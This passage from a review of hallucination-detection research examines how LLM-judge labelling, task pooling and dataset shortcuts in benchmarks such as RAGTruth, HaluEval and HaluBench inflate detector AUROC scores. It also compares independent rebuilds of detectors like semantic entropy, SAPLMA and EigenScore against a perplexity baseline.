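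The average gain over all 14 methods was 17 percentage points, and only one method gained nothing. The experiment shows how much a method can gain from the choice among the usual markers, not that anyone has selected a marker in this way. A team could benefit without intending to, for example by keeping the first threshold that gave sensible results. The choice of marker can matter more than the method. With a favourable marker, perplexity enters the top three more often than either EigenScore or ordinary semantic entropy does with its most favourable marker.

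The reference column is also relevant to the dispute about length. Even with averaged LLM judges, answer length ranked among the top three methods in 31.2% of cases, the fourth-highest share of the 14 methods. This is closer to the result from Janiak and colleagues than to a consistent last place.

### LLM judges as a remedy

All three teams that studied correctness functions directly recommend LLM judges over word overlap for short factual answers. Human marks support this recommendation, but LLM judges also make errors. In the sample that Janiak and colleagues selected for difficulty, about a quarter of the answers that GPT-4o-mini flagged as wrong were right according to human markers.

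The same judge can also mark an answer differently when it samples its reply again, and changing the prompt or model adds further variation. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated that the choice of a single judge can give a detector's AUROC a standard deviation of up to 0.04, or a 95% range of about ±0.08. That is as large as many reported leads. But the uncertainty of a lead is probably smaller, because a harsh or lenient judge tends to move all detectors' scores together.

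As a remedy, they compute AUROC separately with each of several judges and average the results. The judges were versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, run with two prompts and two temperatures. Averaging over four judges halved the standard deviation, as statistically expected, and using more than about ten added little. All the marking for their experiments cost only about $40, because a judge writes just a word or two per answer.

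Averaging across judges reduces the errors that differ between them but not the errors they share. Ielanskyi and colleagues found shared errors when they tested judges on COLLIE, a set of writing tasks with exact constraints that a program can check. A valid text may look nothing like the reference text. Most judges ranked the detectors differently from the exact check. Only the largest judges came close, once the prompt presented the reference as an example instead of the expected answer. Tasks such as code don't need a judge, because tests can establish whether an answer works.

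Santilli and colleagues warn that a judge and a detector may also share errors if both use the same language model. If both misread the same answers, the detector will appear better than it is. Writing style could have a similar effect on detectors that ask a model to state its confidence in words. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human marks before using it on a new task.

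Changing the judge sometimes has little effect on how detectors compare. Agnimo and colleagues replaced their main judge, Llama 3.1 70B, with a Qwen model. The two models' labels agreed closely on short factual questions and on invented entities. On long answers, the Qwen model flagged fewer hallucinations but ranked the answers similarly, and the comparison between detectors hardly changed. This fits the theory that a judge can be too lenient without favouring any detector, as long as its leniency is unrelated to the detectors' scores.

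A faulty reference can lead any marker to misjudge an answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues inspected the 15 TriviaQA items on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious labelling problems in most of them. One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, and the accepted answers include several names for the Scottish county of Sutherland. Another asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and the reference is "(Wild) at", apparently a damaged copy of "wild cat". Human marking may not help with such items either. For instance, Santilli and colleagues told annotators to compare each answer with the reference and ignore their own knowledge.

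## Clues in the test data that give the answer away

Even if every label is correct, a high AUROC does not prove that a detector finds errors. Suppose a test set combines two tasks with different prompt formats, and the tested model makes far more mistakes on one of them. A detector that recognises only the format will then give most wrong answers higher risk scores than most right ones. The format is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label without revealing any error. Separating training data from test data does not help, because both contain the same shortcut.

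Reusing the same test sets gives shortcuts more influence. Researchers usually try many versions of a method, with different layers, prompts or formulas, and keep the ones that score best on the standard sets. A version that happens to respond to a shortcut scores higher, so researchers are more likely to publish it and base the next method on it, even if no one has noticed the shortcut. This is one form of benchmark overfitting, in which scores on a test set rise faster than performance on the task it is meant to represent.

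### A rule that never reads the answer

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the set of answers based on supplied documents, contains a shortcut of this kind. Its responses come from six language models from 2023, which were all given the same 2,965 prompts covering three tasks: answering everyday questions from retrieved passages, summarising news articles, and describing a restaurant or bar from a structured record and a few customer reviews (data-to-text writing). Two people independently marked the unsupported passages in each of the 17,790 responses. They agreed on whether a response contained any such passages 91.8% of the time, and a third review followed when their marks differed considerably. A strength of the set is that the models made the errors on their own.

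Error rates differ widely between the tasks. Unsupported passages appeared in 68.6% of the data-to-text responses, compared with 29.1% of the answers to questions and about 30% of the news summaries. One cause was that some models took an empty field in a record to mean "no", which counted as a hallucination.

*ReDeEP* (2024) reported consistent gains over earlier detectors on RAGTruth, with all three tasks scored together, and on Dolly, a second set of answers based on documents. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared those results with a rule that gives a risk score of 1 to every data-to-text item and 0 to everything else, without using the response. On Llama 2 7B's RAGTruth responses, the rule has an AUROC of 0.712. The published scores are 0.733 and 0.746 for ReDeEP's two versions,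 0.714 for semantic entropy probes and 0.704 for SAPLMA.

Pooling can produce such a score, for example, when a model answers ten questions in each of two tasks and the detector identifies only which task each answer comes from.

| Task | Wrong answers | Right answers | Detector's score for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 0.1 |

Within each task all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the tasks gives 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. In 64 of them, a wrong answer from task A outscores a right answer from task B. In 4, a wrong answer from B scores below a right answer from A. The other 32 pairs are ties and count half. The pooled AUROC is (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80, although the detector does not separate wrong answers from right ones in either task.

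The 0.712 comes from the same count. RAGTruth's test split has 150 responses from Llama 2 7B for each task, of which 123 are hallucinated in data-to-text writing, 52 in question answering and 51 in summarisation. Pairing each of the 226 hallucinated responses with each of the 224 others gives 50,624 pairs. The rule orders 24,231 correctly, reverses 2,781 and ties on the rest. Only 27% of the pairs compare two responses to the same task, so a pooled AUROC depends mostly on comparisons between tasks.

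Dubanowska and colleagues also ran ReDeEP on each task separately. These are the AUROC scores of the version that works token by token:

| Tested model | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summarisation | All tasks pooled | Rule, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 | 0.728 |

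(For Llama 3 8B, another table in the paper gives the rule 0.708, but 0.728 fits the listed error rates.)

For every model, the pooled score is higher than on any single task. If the separate and pooled scores for Llama 2 7B come from the same run, ReDeEP ordered about 80% of the pairs from different tasks correctly, but only 55% of the pairs from the same task. The rule orders 79% and 50% correctly, counting ties as half. ReDeEP's advantage over the rule therefore comes mostly from a weak ability to find errors within a task. That ability is clearer on Llama 2 13B, at least for data-to-text writing and question answering.

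A detector that reads internal states can easily identify which task a prompt belongs to. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression on Llama 2 7B's last-layer activations to recognise prompts with structured records, and it separated them perfectly from the other prompts in the test data. Such detectors could therefore use this shortcut, though the result doesn't show that ReDeEP does. Still, a high pooled score on RAGTruth is weak evidence without separate results for each task. Niu and colleagues had reported such results in their own paper.

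### Simple probes and unfamiliar data

Dubanowska and colleagues next asked whether ReDeEP does better than much simpler methods. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on the activations at the last token of each response. The scores for Llama 2 7B were:

| Detector | Data-to-text | Question answering | Summarisation | All tasks pooled |
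|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| Logistic regression | 0.656 | 0.690 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| Random forest | 0.523 | 0.682 | 0.641 | 0.699 |
| SAPLMA | 0.548 | 0.570 | 0.596 | 0.749 |

The logistic regression beats ReDeEP on all three tasks. On Llama 3 8B, however, it falls behind on summarisation and on the pooled data, though it scores 0.875 on question answering, far above ReDeEP's 0.597. ReDeEP could still be useful where labels are scarce, even if a probe beats it, because it uses labelled examples only for tuning, whereas the probes train on them.

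The comparison has two flaws with opposite effects. Dubanowska and colleagues report the probes' results for the best layer, which favours the probes. But many of the probes' AUROC values equal their recall to several decimal places, which suggests that the AUROC was calculated from yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores. In that case, it is the average of the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers not flagged. Discarding the grades usually lowers AUROC, so the probes may rank answers better than the reported values indicate.

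The second flaw matters more for the paper's best-known conclusion, that detectors do little better than guessing on unfamiliar data. Dubanowska and colleagues tested this by training detectors on RAGTruth and applying them to Llama 2 7B's answers to SQuAD questions, with Llama 3 70B as the judge. The logistic regression scored 0.514, the random forest 0.503, ReDeEP 0.516 and SAPLMA 0.552. When trained on SQuAD itself, the logistic regression reached 0.686 and the random forest 0.658.

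A probe can score 0.5 here either because it ranks the new answers no better than chance or because it ranks them well but places nearly all of them on the same side of its threshold. Yes-or-no verdicts cannot distinguish these cases. The logistic regression's F1 score on SQuAD is 0.33, which is what a classifier gets on balanced data if it gives almost every answer the same verdict. Some of the apparent failure may therefore come from a badly placed threshold, which a user could correct with a few labelled examples.

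ReDeEP's score on SQuAD does not have this problem, but the change of dataset does not explain the weak result, because its AUROC was the same 0.516 with settings chosen on SQuAD. Dolly provides more direct evidence of the effect of changing datasets. With Llama 3 8B, ReDeEP scored 0.622 on Dolly using settings chosen on Dolly, but 0.501 using settings chosen on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, switching to Dolly's settings lowered the score only slightly, from 0.754 to 0.723. A user with no labelled data from the new source could not know whether to expect a large or small loss.

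### Scoring tasks and models separately

Pooling inflates scores even for a detector that works well within each task. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (*Grounding Probes*, 2026) trained a logistic regression on the activations of an "observer", a separate model that reads the documents, question and response but generates nothing. Because the observer is separate, the detector can judge text from commercial models whose activations are inaccessible. They trained the detector on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses and tested it on 2,700 others from the same six models.

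The table shows the results for the largest observer, Qwen2.5 14B. The comparison method, LettuceDetect, is a smaller model trained to mark unsupported passages. The blend is a weighted average of the two scores.

| Detector | Everything pooled | Average over three tasks | Average over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding Probe | 0.894 | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.864 | 0.833 | 0.826 |
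| Blend | 0.924 | 0.901 | 0.896 |

Pooling adds 0.02 to 0.04 in each case. Error rates differ as much between the tested models as between the tasks, from 9.3% for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral 7B, so recognising a model's style is a second possible shortcut. The probe's AUROC ranges from 0.811 on GPT-4's responses to 0.916 on Llama 2 13B's. The rule that flags data-to-text items would score about 0.72 on the same 2,700 responses, so the probe's scores show that RAGTruth contains a signal well beyond the type of task.

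Weak detectors can gain much more from pooling. MiniCheck, a model built to check whether a document supports a claim, scored 0.663 on the pooled data, although its best score on any single task was 0.605. It was not trained on RAGTruth's labels in this experiment. A detector can therefore benefit from pooling without learning a shortcut from labelled examples, as long as its scores happen to be higher on the task with more errors.

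Response length alone reached 0.664 on the pooled data, matching MiniCheck. Most of that also disappears when the tasks are separated, with length scoring 0.482 on data-to-text writing and 0.515 on summarisation, but 0.712 on question answering. To see how much the Grounding Probe relied on length, Rathmayr and colleagues sorted the responses into ten groups by length and compared only responses within the same group. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.894 to 0.881, so length explains little of its success. They did not isolate other shortcuts, and the probe could have learned annotators' conventions that would not apply elsewhere, such as how to treat empty fields.

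*Grounding Probes* also discloses, unusually, that Rathmayr and colleagues scored about 944 configurations on the same 2,700 test responses before reporting the best. To estimate the effect of this reuse, they took 84 of the possible choices, picked the best on a random half of the responses and scored it on the other half. Over 400 such splits, the chosen configuration's score was only 0.002 higher on the first half than on the second.

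This suggests that luck had little effect, as expected with a test set of that size. But the check cannot detect a shortcut, because both halves contain the same tasks and models. Pooling the tasks raised the probe's score by 0.035, more than 15 times the measured effect of selection. A larger test set from the same sources would reduce the effect of luck but not the effect of shortcuts.

### Wrong answers written to order

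The errors in RAGTruth are ones that models made without being asked to. Other test sets contain wrong answers that someone asked a language model to write. This creates a different shortcut, because the right and wrong answers come from different sources and a detector can learn to tell the sources apart.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built *HaluEval*, one of the best-known sets of this kind. For its question-answering part, they took 10,000 questions and their right answers from an existing set, HotpotQA. They gave ChatGPT each question, its supporting text and the right answer, and asked for a false answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". ChatGPT wrote two candidates and then selected the more plausible one. The right answers are often just a name or a short phrase, and the instructions allowed the false ones about five more words. The false answers are usually longer,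 so length can reveal the label, and so can ChatGPT's style.

Li, Cheng and colleagues showed models one answer at a time and asked whether it was hallucinated. ChatGPT was right on only 62.6% of the question-answering items. The set can thus be hard for a model that tries to check the facts, even though a detector can do well on it by learning what ChatGPT's made-up answers look like.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that much of the reported progress in hallucination detection comes from test sets that supply both right and false answers. They ran 22 detectors on six test sets with Llama 3.3 70B, and four of those detectors on two of the sets with 11 more models. Four of the six sets supply both kinds of answer: HaluEval, the medical set MedHallu, a set of legal questions, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe the other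 two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, as freely generated and largely without clues that give the answer away.

To measure how much an answer's wording gives away, Hussain and Kantarcioglu use a text control that scores the answer by its word overlap with the reference answer, giving rare words more weight. The control has no access to a model's internal states, yet its AUROC on HaluEval is 0.98. They reason that a detector with a similar score may be responding only to differences in wording, so they treat any score within 0.05 of the control's as suspect.

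The control doesn't support that inference, because it uses the reference answers, which ordinary detectors don't have. In HaluEval, the right answer is the reference, so if the control compares each answer with the reference, every right answer gets a similarity of 1 and almost every false one gets less. The AUROC would be close to 1.0 even if the false answers had no distinctive length or style.

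In the main test by Li, Cheng and colleagues, the prompt contains one of the two answers, chosen at random. The control would be more relevant if the prompt contained both, as Hussain and Kantarcioglu say it does in HaluEval. A better control would be a text classifier given only the detector's input and trained on the training split. If it matched the detectors, wording alone could explain their scores.

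The paper's other, more direct argument concerns DRIFT, a supervised probe that Hussain and Kantarcioglu introduce in the same paper. DRIFT averages a model's activations over an answer at four upper layers and trains a logistic regression on the differences between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but 0.62 on freshly generated answers to HaluEval questions. This is the right kind of comparison because it changes the source of the answers but keeps the same set of questions.

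A drop is plausible given how HaluEval's false answers were made, but the evidence for its size is weak. The paper reports the result in one sentence and does not give the number of answers, the marking method or a confidence interval. It also does not state whether DRIFT was retrained on the new answers. Real errors may be harder to detect than invented ones, so a shortcut may not account for the whole drop of 0.34.

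### The supposedly clean benchmark

Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude in PARALLAX that supervised probes detect something real. This is the paper's main positive finding, and it depends on HaluBench, where DRIFT scored 0.915 and SAPLMA 0.911. They describe HaluBench as a set of freely generated answers marked by an LLM judge, but Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), who built it, describe a different process in *Lynx*.

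| Source of the items | Number | Origin of the false answers |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 10,000 | ChatGPT wrote them on request |
| FinanceBench, DROP, COVID-QA and PubMedQA | 4,000 | GPT-4o altered right answers on request |
| RAGTruth | 900 | Models made the errors themselves |

Only about 6% of HaluBench consists of freely generated responses. Two thirds comes from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu give no weight in their conclusions. For the four sources in the second row, GPT-4o made false answers by subtly changing correct ones, and each answer's label depends on whether GPT-4o changed it. Human annotators checked 200 of these items and agreed with 94% of the labels, so the labels are mostly correct, but the false answers are artificial.

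Like PARALLAX, *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) misdescribes HaluBench, calling it "real world LLM prompt and response examples". Ravi and colleagues themselves refer to samples from "real-world domains", which accurately describes the subject matter but not the errors.

PARALLAX's results for its own text control are inconsistent, which should have raised doubts. One figure shows the control scoring about 0.50 on the freely generated sets, but the main table gives it 0.77 on HaluBench and no score on RAGTruth, which lacks reference answers. By this measure, HaluBench has a stronger text signal than MedHallu (0.71) or TruthfulQA (0.69), both of which count as contaminated.

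The results for Lynx, the detector that Ravi and colleagues introduced with HaluBench, also suggest that the origin of the errors matters. Lynx is a version of Llama 3 70B with further training on 2,400 examples, many of which contained GPT-4o alterations of the same kind as those in the test set. These are the accuracy scores before and after that training:

| Part of HaluBench | Llama 3 70B | Lynx | Change in points |
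|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 69.4% | 86.4% | +17.0 |
| COVID-QA | 85.0% | 97.5% | +12.5 |
| FinanceBench | 72.7% | 81.4% | +8.7 |
| PubMedQA | 82.6% | 90.4% | +7.8 |
| HaluEval | 87.0% | 88.4% | +1.4 |
| RAGTruth | 83.8% | 80.2% | −3.6 |

The large gains are all on answers that GPT-4o altered. On RAGTruth, the only part with naturally occurring errors, Lynx got worse, even though its training included some RAGTruth examples. Lynx may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's edits or become better at reading the scientific, financial and numerical passages in those four sets, but the scores don't show which.

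The RAGTruth result is also weaker than its accuracy suggests. Only 160 of the 900 responses contain hallucinations, so a detector that accepts every response would have an accuracy of 82.2%, two points higher than Lynx's. Ravi and colleagues raised the score on the RAGTruth part to 85.8% after adding 2,000 RAGTruth examples to the training data.

HaluBench is also an unsuitable test for some of the detectors in PARALLAX, because the tested models did not write the answers they were judging. PARALLAX's version of EigenScore measures how much ten fresh answers from Llama 3.3 differ, so its score does not depend on the supplied answer. Ravi and colleagues chose the questions for GPT-4o's altered items at random, so a score based only on the question could not predict the label for those items. EigenScore's result of 0.50 is therefore no evidence against the method. PARALLAX's activation-variance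 detector also uses only fresh samples, yet it scored 0.82, which is hard to explain.

SelfCheckGPT compares the supplied answer with the fresh ones, but it too was tested outside the setting it was designed for. It scored 0.54 and 0.58 on Llama 3.1 8B in PARALLAX, while Li and colleagues measured 0.74 on question answering for the same variant and model in OpenHalDet.

### Numbers that disagree within PARALLAX

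The paper reports DRIFT's performance on Llama 3.3 70B in several places. One table gives the results of training the probe on one set and testing it on another. Its diagonal, where the training and test sets are the same, should match the main results. A third table reports checks on the scores above 0.85.

| Test set | Main results | Diagonal of the transfer table | Check of high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
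| HaluEval | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| MedHallu | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.73 | 0.60 | not included |
| Legal questions | 0.53 | 0.48 | not included |
| RAGTruth | 0.47 | 0.44 | not included |
| HaluBench | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

None of the diagonal scores matches, and on HaluEval the gap of 0.32 is almost as large as the drop that Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute to freshly generated answers. On MedHallu, DRIFT is near chance, below chance or highly accurate, depending on the table. The paper mentions no difference in settings that would explain this. SAPLMA's scores are similarly puzzling, since it reached 0.91 on HaluBench but only 0.54 on HaluEval, the source of most HaluBench items.

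Hussain and Kantarcioglu also apply their rule for suspect scores inconsistently. DRIFT's score of 0.96 on HaluEval is within 0.02 of the text control's, but they do not flag it. Its 0.73 on TruthfulQA is only 0.04 above the control's, yet they describe the gap as verified.

PARALLAX also claims that the text control explains 81% of the variation in detector scores on the four sets with supplied answers. This cannot be true of the scores in the main table, because the control has only one value per set. It can therefore explain only differences between sets, which account for about 5% of the variation. Most of the variation is between detectors on the same set. On HaluEval, scores range from 0.43 to 1.00, and ten of the 22 detectors score between 0.45 and 0.55. Most of the older methods in PARALLAX did not benefit from the supposed shortcut.

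### Whether RAGTruth is unsolved

PARALLAX reports in its text that all 22 methods score between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, which would make RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for detectors based on activations. But in its main table, activation variance scores 0.78 and another detector, PRISM, scores 0.39. The 0.78 contradicts the claim that every method fails, but it needs an explanation before anyone relies on it, because activation variance doesn't use the response it is scoring.

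Even without that exception, the experiment is too small to show that nothing works. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth responses and held out a fifth for testing. With 100 test responses, a detector that only guesses would score anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.62 in 95% of experiments. (The narrow confidence intervals that they report for other sets suggest that they may have scored all 500 responses, which would shrink that range to about 0.45 to 0.55.)

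Rathmayr and colleagues obtained 0.879 to 0.894 on the same benchmark with similar probes. Neither study's probe read the activations of the model that wrote the response, so that cannot explain the difference. The choice of tasks explains little of it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe their sample as news and question answering, so it may have left out data-to-text writing and the easy comparisons between tasks, but the best Grounding Probe scored 0.838 on summarisation alone and 0.858 on question answering alone.

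The amount of training data is a more likely cause. DRIFT learned the weights of 49,164 features from 400 RAGTruth responses. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 responses and reduced the activations to 512 features. Without that reduction or stronger regularisation, their largest probe ranked its training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.801 on the test data. In a preliminary experiment with about 4,000 training responses, their four observers scored 0.73 to 0.80.

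PARALLAX's most consistent result is that supervised probes perform well on HaluBench. Across 12 models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both averaged 0.879, and neither scored below 0.77 on any model. These probes can evidently separate right answers from false ones that a language model wrote on request. It is unclear how much of that ability depends on the content of the answers, because Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not train a classifier on the text alone.

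## What happens when other teams rebuild the methods

Faulty marking and clues in the test data can make a detector score higher without being better. To find out how many reported gains are real, other teams have to rebuild the detectors and compare them on the same answers, which several have now done. Most of the rebuilt detectors do worse than simple baselines, but the teams sometimes disagree about how well the same detector works on the same tested model.

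### One set of answers for sixteen detectors

Li and colleagues published OpenHalDet in June 2026. It covers 16 detectors, 17 datasets and four main tested models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. It also covers a fifth model, Llama 3.3 70B, on seven of the datasets.

The benchmark's Appendix B lists how the developers of each detector first tested it. These are the settings for seven of them:

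| Detector | Original tested models | Original test data |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral models | Trivia, Wikipedia, Google, biomedical and arithmetic questions |
| EigenScore | LLaMA 7B and 13B, OPT 6.7B | CoQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions, TriviaQA |
| SelfCheckGPT | GPT-3 | Biographies |
| HaloScope | Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B, OPT 6.7B and 13B | TruthfulQA, TriviaQA, CoQA, TyDiQA |
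| MIND | Six models, including Falcon 40B and GPT-J 6B | HELM, a collection of outputs from several models |
| Semantic entropy probes | Mistral 7B, Phi-3 Mini, Llama 2 7B and 70B | Biomedical questions, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SQuAD |
| SAPLMA | OPT 6.7B, Llama 2 7B | True and false statements |

(The appendix omits TriviaQA for EigenScore.) SelfCheckGPT, MIND and SAPLMA share no datasets with the other detectors. The developers also reported their main results in different measures, so nobody could rank the detectors from the original numbers.

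OpenHalDet replaces these separate settings with one pipeline. A small program for each dataset converts its items into a common format, with fields for the question, any supporting text, the answer options, the accepted answers and any known wrong answers. The pipeline then writes a prompt in the tested model's own chat format. The model generates one main answer, which every detector judges, and five more at a temperature of 1.0 for the detectors that compare samples. The pipeline stores all the answers with their token probabilities and internal states, and each detector reads only the signals it needs.

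Li and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to label each main answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and they drop the abstentions. They use 60% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The training portion is not used for detectors that need no training.

Li and colleagues choose the direction of the scores on the test set, which inflates the results of weak detectors. A detector that ranks answers backwards is scored on the reverse order, and none of their published AUROC scores is below 0.5. The effect is largest on small test sets. For Llama 3.2 3B, the code-writing set HumanEval has only 33 test answers, and the 95% interval for perplexity's AUROC runs from 0.30 to 0.77. With that much noise, a detector that guessed at random would average about 0.60 under this scoring instead of 0.50.

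### How many detectors beat perplexity

Perplexity is a demanding test for the newer detectors because it takes almost no compute. OpenHalDet's results have 17 rows, one for perplexity and 16 to compare with it, including two variants of SelfCheckGPT. The table uses the average AUROC over the eight question-answering datasets.

| Tested model | Perplexity | Rows above it | Detectors above it |
|---|---|---|---|
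| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.760 | 4 of 16 | PRISM 0.820, SAPLMA 0.810, semantic entropy probe 0.810, MIND 0.775 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.712 | 3 of 16 | MIND 0.784, SAPLMA 0.760, PRISM 0.741 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.666 | 4 of 16 | SAPLMA 0.809, self-evaluation 0.769, MIND 0.754, PRISM 0.737 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.672 | 5 of 16 | MIND 0.783, SAPLMA 0.740, self-evaluation 0.739, semantic entropy probe 0.729, PRISM 0.710 |

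Other detectors beat perplexity in 16 of the 64 comparisons. Training explains most of these wins. Five of the detectors are trained on GPT-4o-mini's correctness labels for the same dataset they are tested on: SAPLMA, MIND, the semantic entropy probe, PRISM (a probe that first prompts the model to consider whether the answer is true) and ICR Probe (which tracks how internal states change from layer to layer). They win 14 of their 20 comparisons. The detectors in the other 11 rows win 2 of 44, both by self-evaluation, a version of P(True), on the two Qwen models. Semantic entropy, EigenScore, SelfCheckGPT, lexical similarity and HaloScope never beat perplexity on this average.

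A probe usually beats perplexity when the user has hundreds or thousands of labelled answers from the same source. For detectors that don't need labels, the gains their developers reported almost never appear in OpenHalDet's averages for question answering.

Training does not guarantee a high score. ICR Probe uses the same labels as the other trained methods but scores only 0.58 to 0.61. Its developers had tested it on HaluEval, SQuAD, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, all of which are in OpenHalDet, so unfamiliar data probably does not explain the low scores. Newer probes are not reliably better either. SAPLMA, from 2023, beats PRISM, from 2025, on three of the four models.

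The amount of labelled data also matters. To measure computing requirements, Li and colleagues ran the detectors with Llama 3.2 3B on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Perplexity averaged 0.773, ahead of the probes MIND (0.629) and SAPLMA (0.583). In the full evaluation on the same datasets, both probes averaged about 0.725 and perplexity averaged 0.673. The small run had only about 20 test answers per dataset, so its scores are rough. In PARALLAX, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA was already close to its best on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers.

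The number of detectors that beat perplexity is fairly stable except on Llama 3.2 3B, where SelfCheckGPT's BERTScore variant trails perplexity by only 0.0004, so a tiny change would add a fourth detector. On Qwen3 8B, all the HotpotQA scores are multiples of 1/64 or halfway between two of them, which suggests that the test set contains only 64 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, possibly drawn from as few as 16 answers. Without HotpotQA, four detectors still beat perplexity on that model. On the five question-answering sets that Llama 3.3 70B answered, the same four probes again beat perplexity, and self-evaluation ties with it.

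The exception is the choice of tasks. If the average covers all 17 datasets, including arithmetic, code and tool use, the number of rows above perplexity on Llama 3.2 3B rises from three to nine, while the other three counts stay the same. Perplexity is close to guessing on Llama 3.2 3B's answers to theorem questions (0.513) and its HumanEval programs (0.526), so almost any signal improves on it there.

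OpenHalDet also leaves out some strong candidates, including Deg and EigV, which measure agreement among sampled answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 uncertainty methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using TriviaQA, arithmetic problems and HumanEval, and these two performed best overall. OpenHalDet's poor results for label-free detectors therefore don't cover all detectors of that kind.

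### The same detectors in four studies

Three other studies rebuilt some of the seven detectors in the first table. *The Illusion of Progress* and PARALLAX both tested EigenScore, and PARALLAX tested five more of the seven. Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, rebuilt semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT as baselines for a new detector. The settings differ in nearly every respect:

| Study | Tested models | Origin of the answers | Labels |
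|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two Llama and two Qwen models, 3B to 14B | The tested model | GPT-4o-mini, refusals dropped |
| *The Illusion of Progress* | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | The tested model | GPT-4o-mini, refusals counted as wrong |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama 3.3 70B | The datasets | Labels supplied with the datasets |
| Bera and colleagues | Mistral 7B | The tested model | Similarity to the reference answer |

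The next table gives the AUROC scores. The OpenHalDet scores are the lowest and highest question-answering averages among the four models. The scores from *The Illusion of Progress* are averages over three question sets, with no examples in the prompt, first for Llama and then for Mistral. The PARALLAX scores are the lowest and highest among six datasets.

| Detector | Li and colleagues | *The Illusion of Progress* | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Bera and colleagues |
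|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59–0.66 | 0.76, 0.71 | not tested | 0.60 |
| EigenScore | 0.59–0.64 | 0.69, 0.66 | 0.50–0.59 | not tested |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI variant) | 0.63–0.74 | not tested | 0.43–0.56 | 0.58 (best combination) |
| HaloScope | 0.57–0.61 | not tested | 0.48–0.67 | not tested |
| MIND | 0.75–0.78 | not tested | 0.48–0.67 | not tested |
| Semantic entropy probes | 0.65–0.81 | not tested | 0.49–0.67 | not tested |
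| SAPLMA | 0.74–0.81 | not tested | 0.46–0.91 | not tested |

The NLI variant of SelfCheckGPT uses a model trained to recognise whether one text contradicts another. Every rebuilt score for semantic entropy is below the original average of 0.79, and every one for EigenScore is below the 0.77 to 0.83 that its developers reported for LLaMA 7B. The rebuilds also used different models, questions and labels, so the drop does not measure how exaggerated the original results were. Comparing the rebuilds with each other is more informative because some of their settings match.

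### Semantic entropy against perplexity

*The Illusion of Progress* and OpenHalDet report opposite results on whether semantic entropy improves on perplexity. In *The Illusion of Progress*, semantic entropy beat perplexity under the LLM judge in 10 of 12 combinations of model, question set and prompt. In OpenHalDet, it did so in 1 of 32 combinations of model and question-answering dataset, Qwen3 8B on the tiny HotpotQA test set.

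Both teams tested Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, and both used GPT-4o-mini to mark the answers. This removes several possible causes, but the conflict remains:

| Evaluation | Semantic entropy | Perplexity | EigenScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Progress*, no examples | 0.832 | 0.789 | 0.734 |
| *The Illusion of Progress*, five examples | 0.849 | 0.826 | 0.762 |
| OpenHalDet | 0.709 | 0.910 | 0.730 |

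Semantic entropy scores 0.12 lower in OpenHalDet than in the run without examples, while perplexity scores 0.12 higher. A faulty rebuild of semantic entropy could therefore explain only half of the reversal.

The treatment of refusals explains very little of it. In the run without examples in the prompt, Llama refused only 39 of the 3,842 TriviaQA questions, and these refusals made up about 3.5% of the answers counted as wrong. Each wrong answer has the same weight in AUROC, so dropping the refusals could change a detector's score by at most about 0.035. Refusals could matter more on other data, such as SQuAD with examples, where they made up about 27% of Llama's wrong answers.

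The number of samples also differed. Janiak and colleagues drew ten per question, and Li and colleagues drew five. Fewer samples give a coarser score. If semantic entropy only counts how many answers fall into each group, five samples allow seven possible values, and every tie between a wrong and a right answer counts as half a point. But SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant used the same five samples in OpenHalDet and scored 0.920 on TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B, slightly above perplexity. Lexical similarity scored 0.759. Five samples evidently contain enough information to do better than 0.709. SelfCheckGPT has an advantage, though, because it compares the samples with the answer being judged, whereas semantic entropy uses only the samples.

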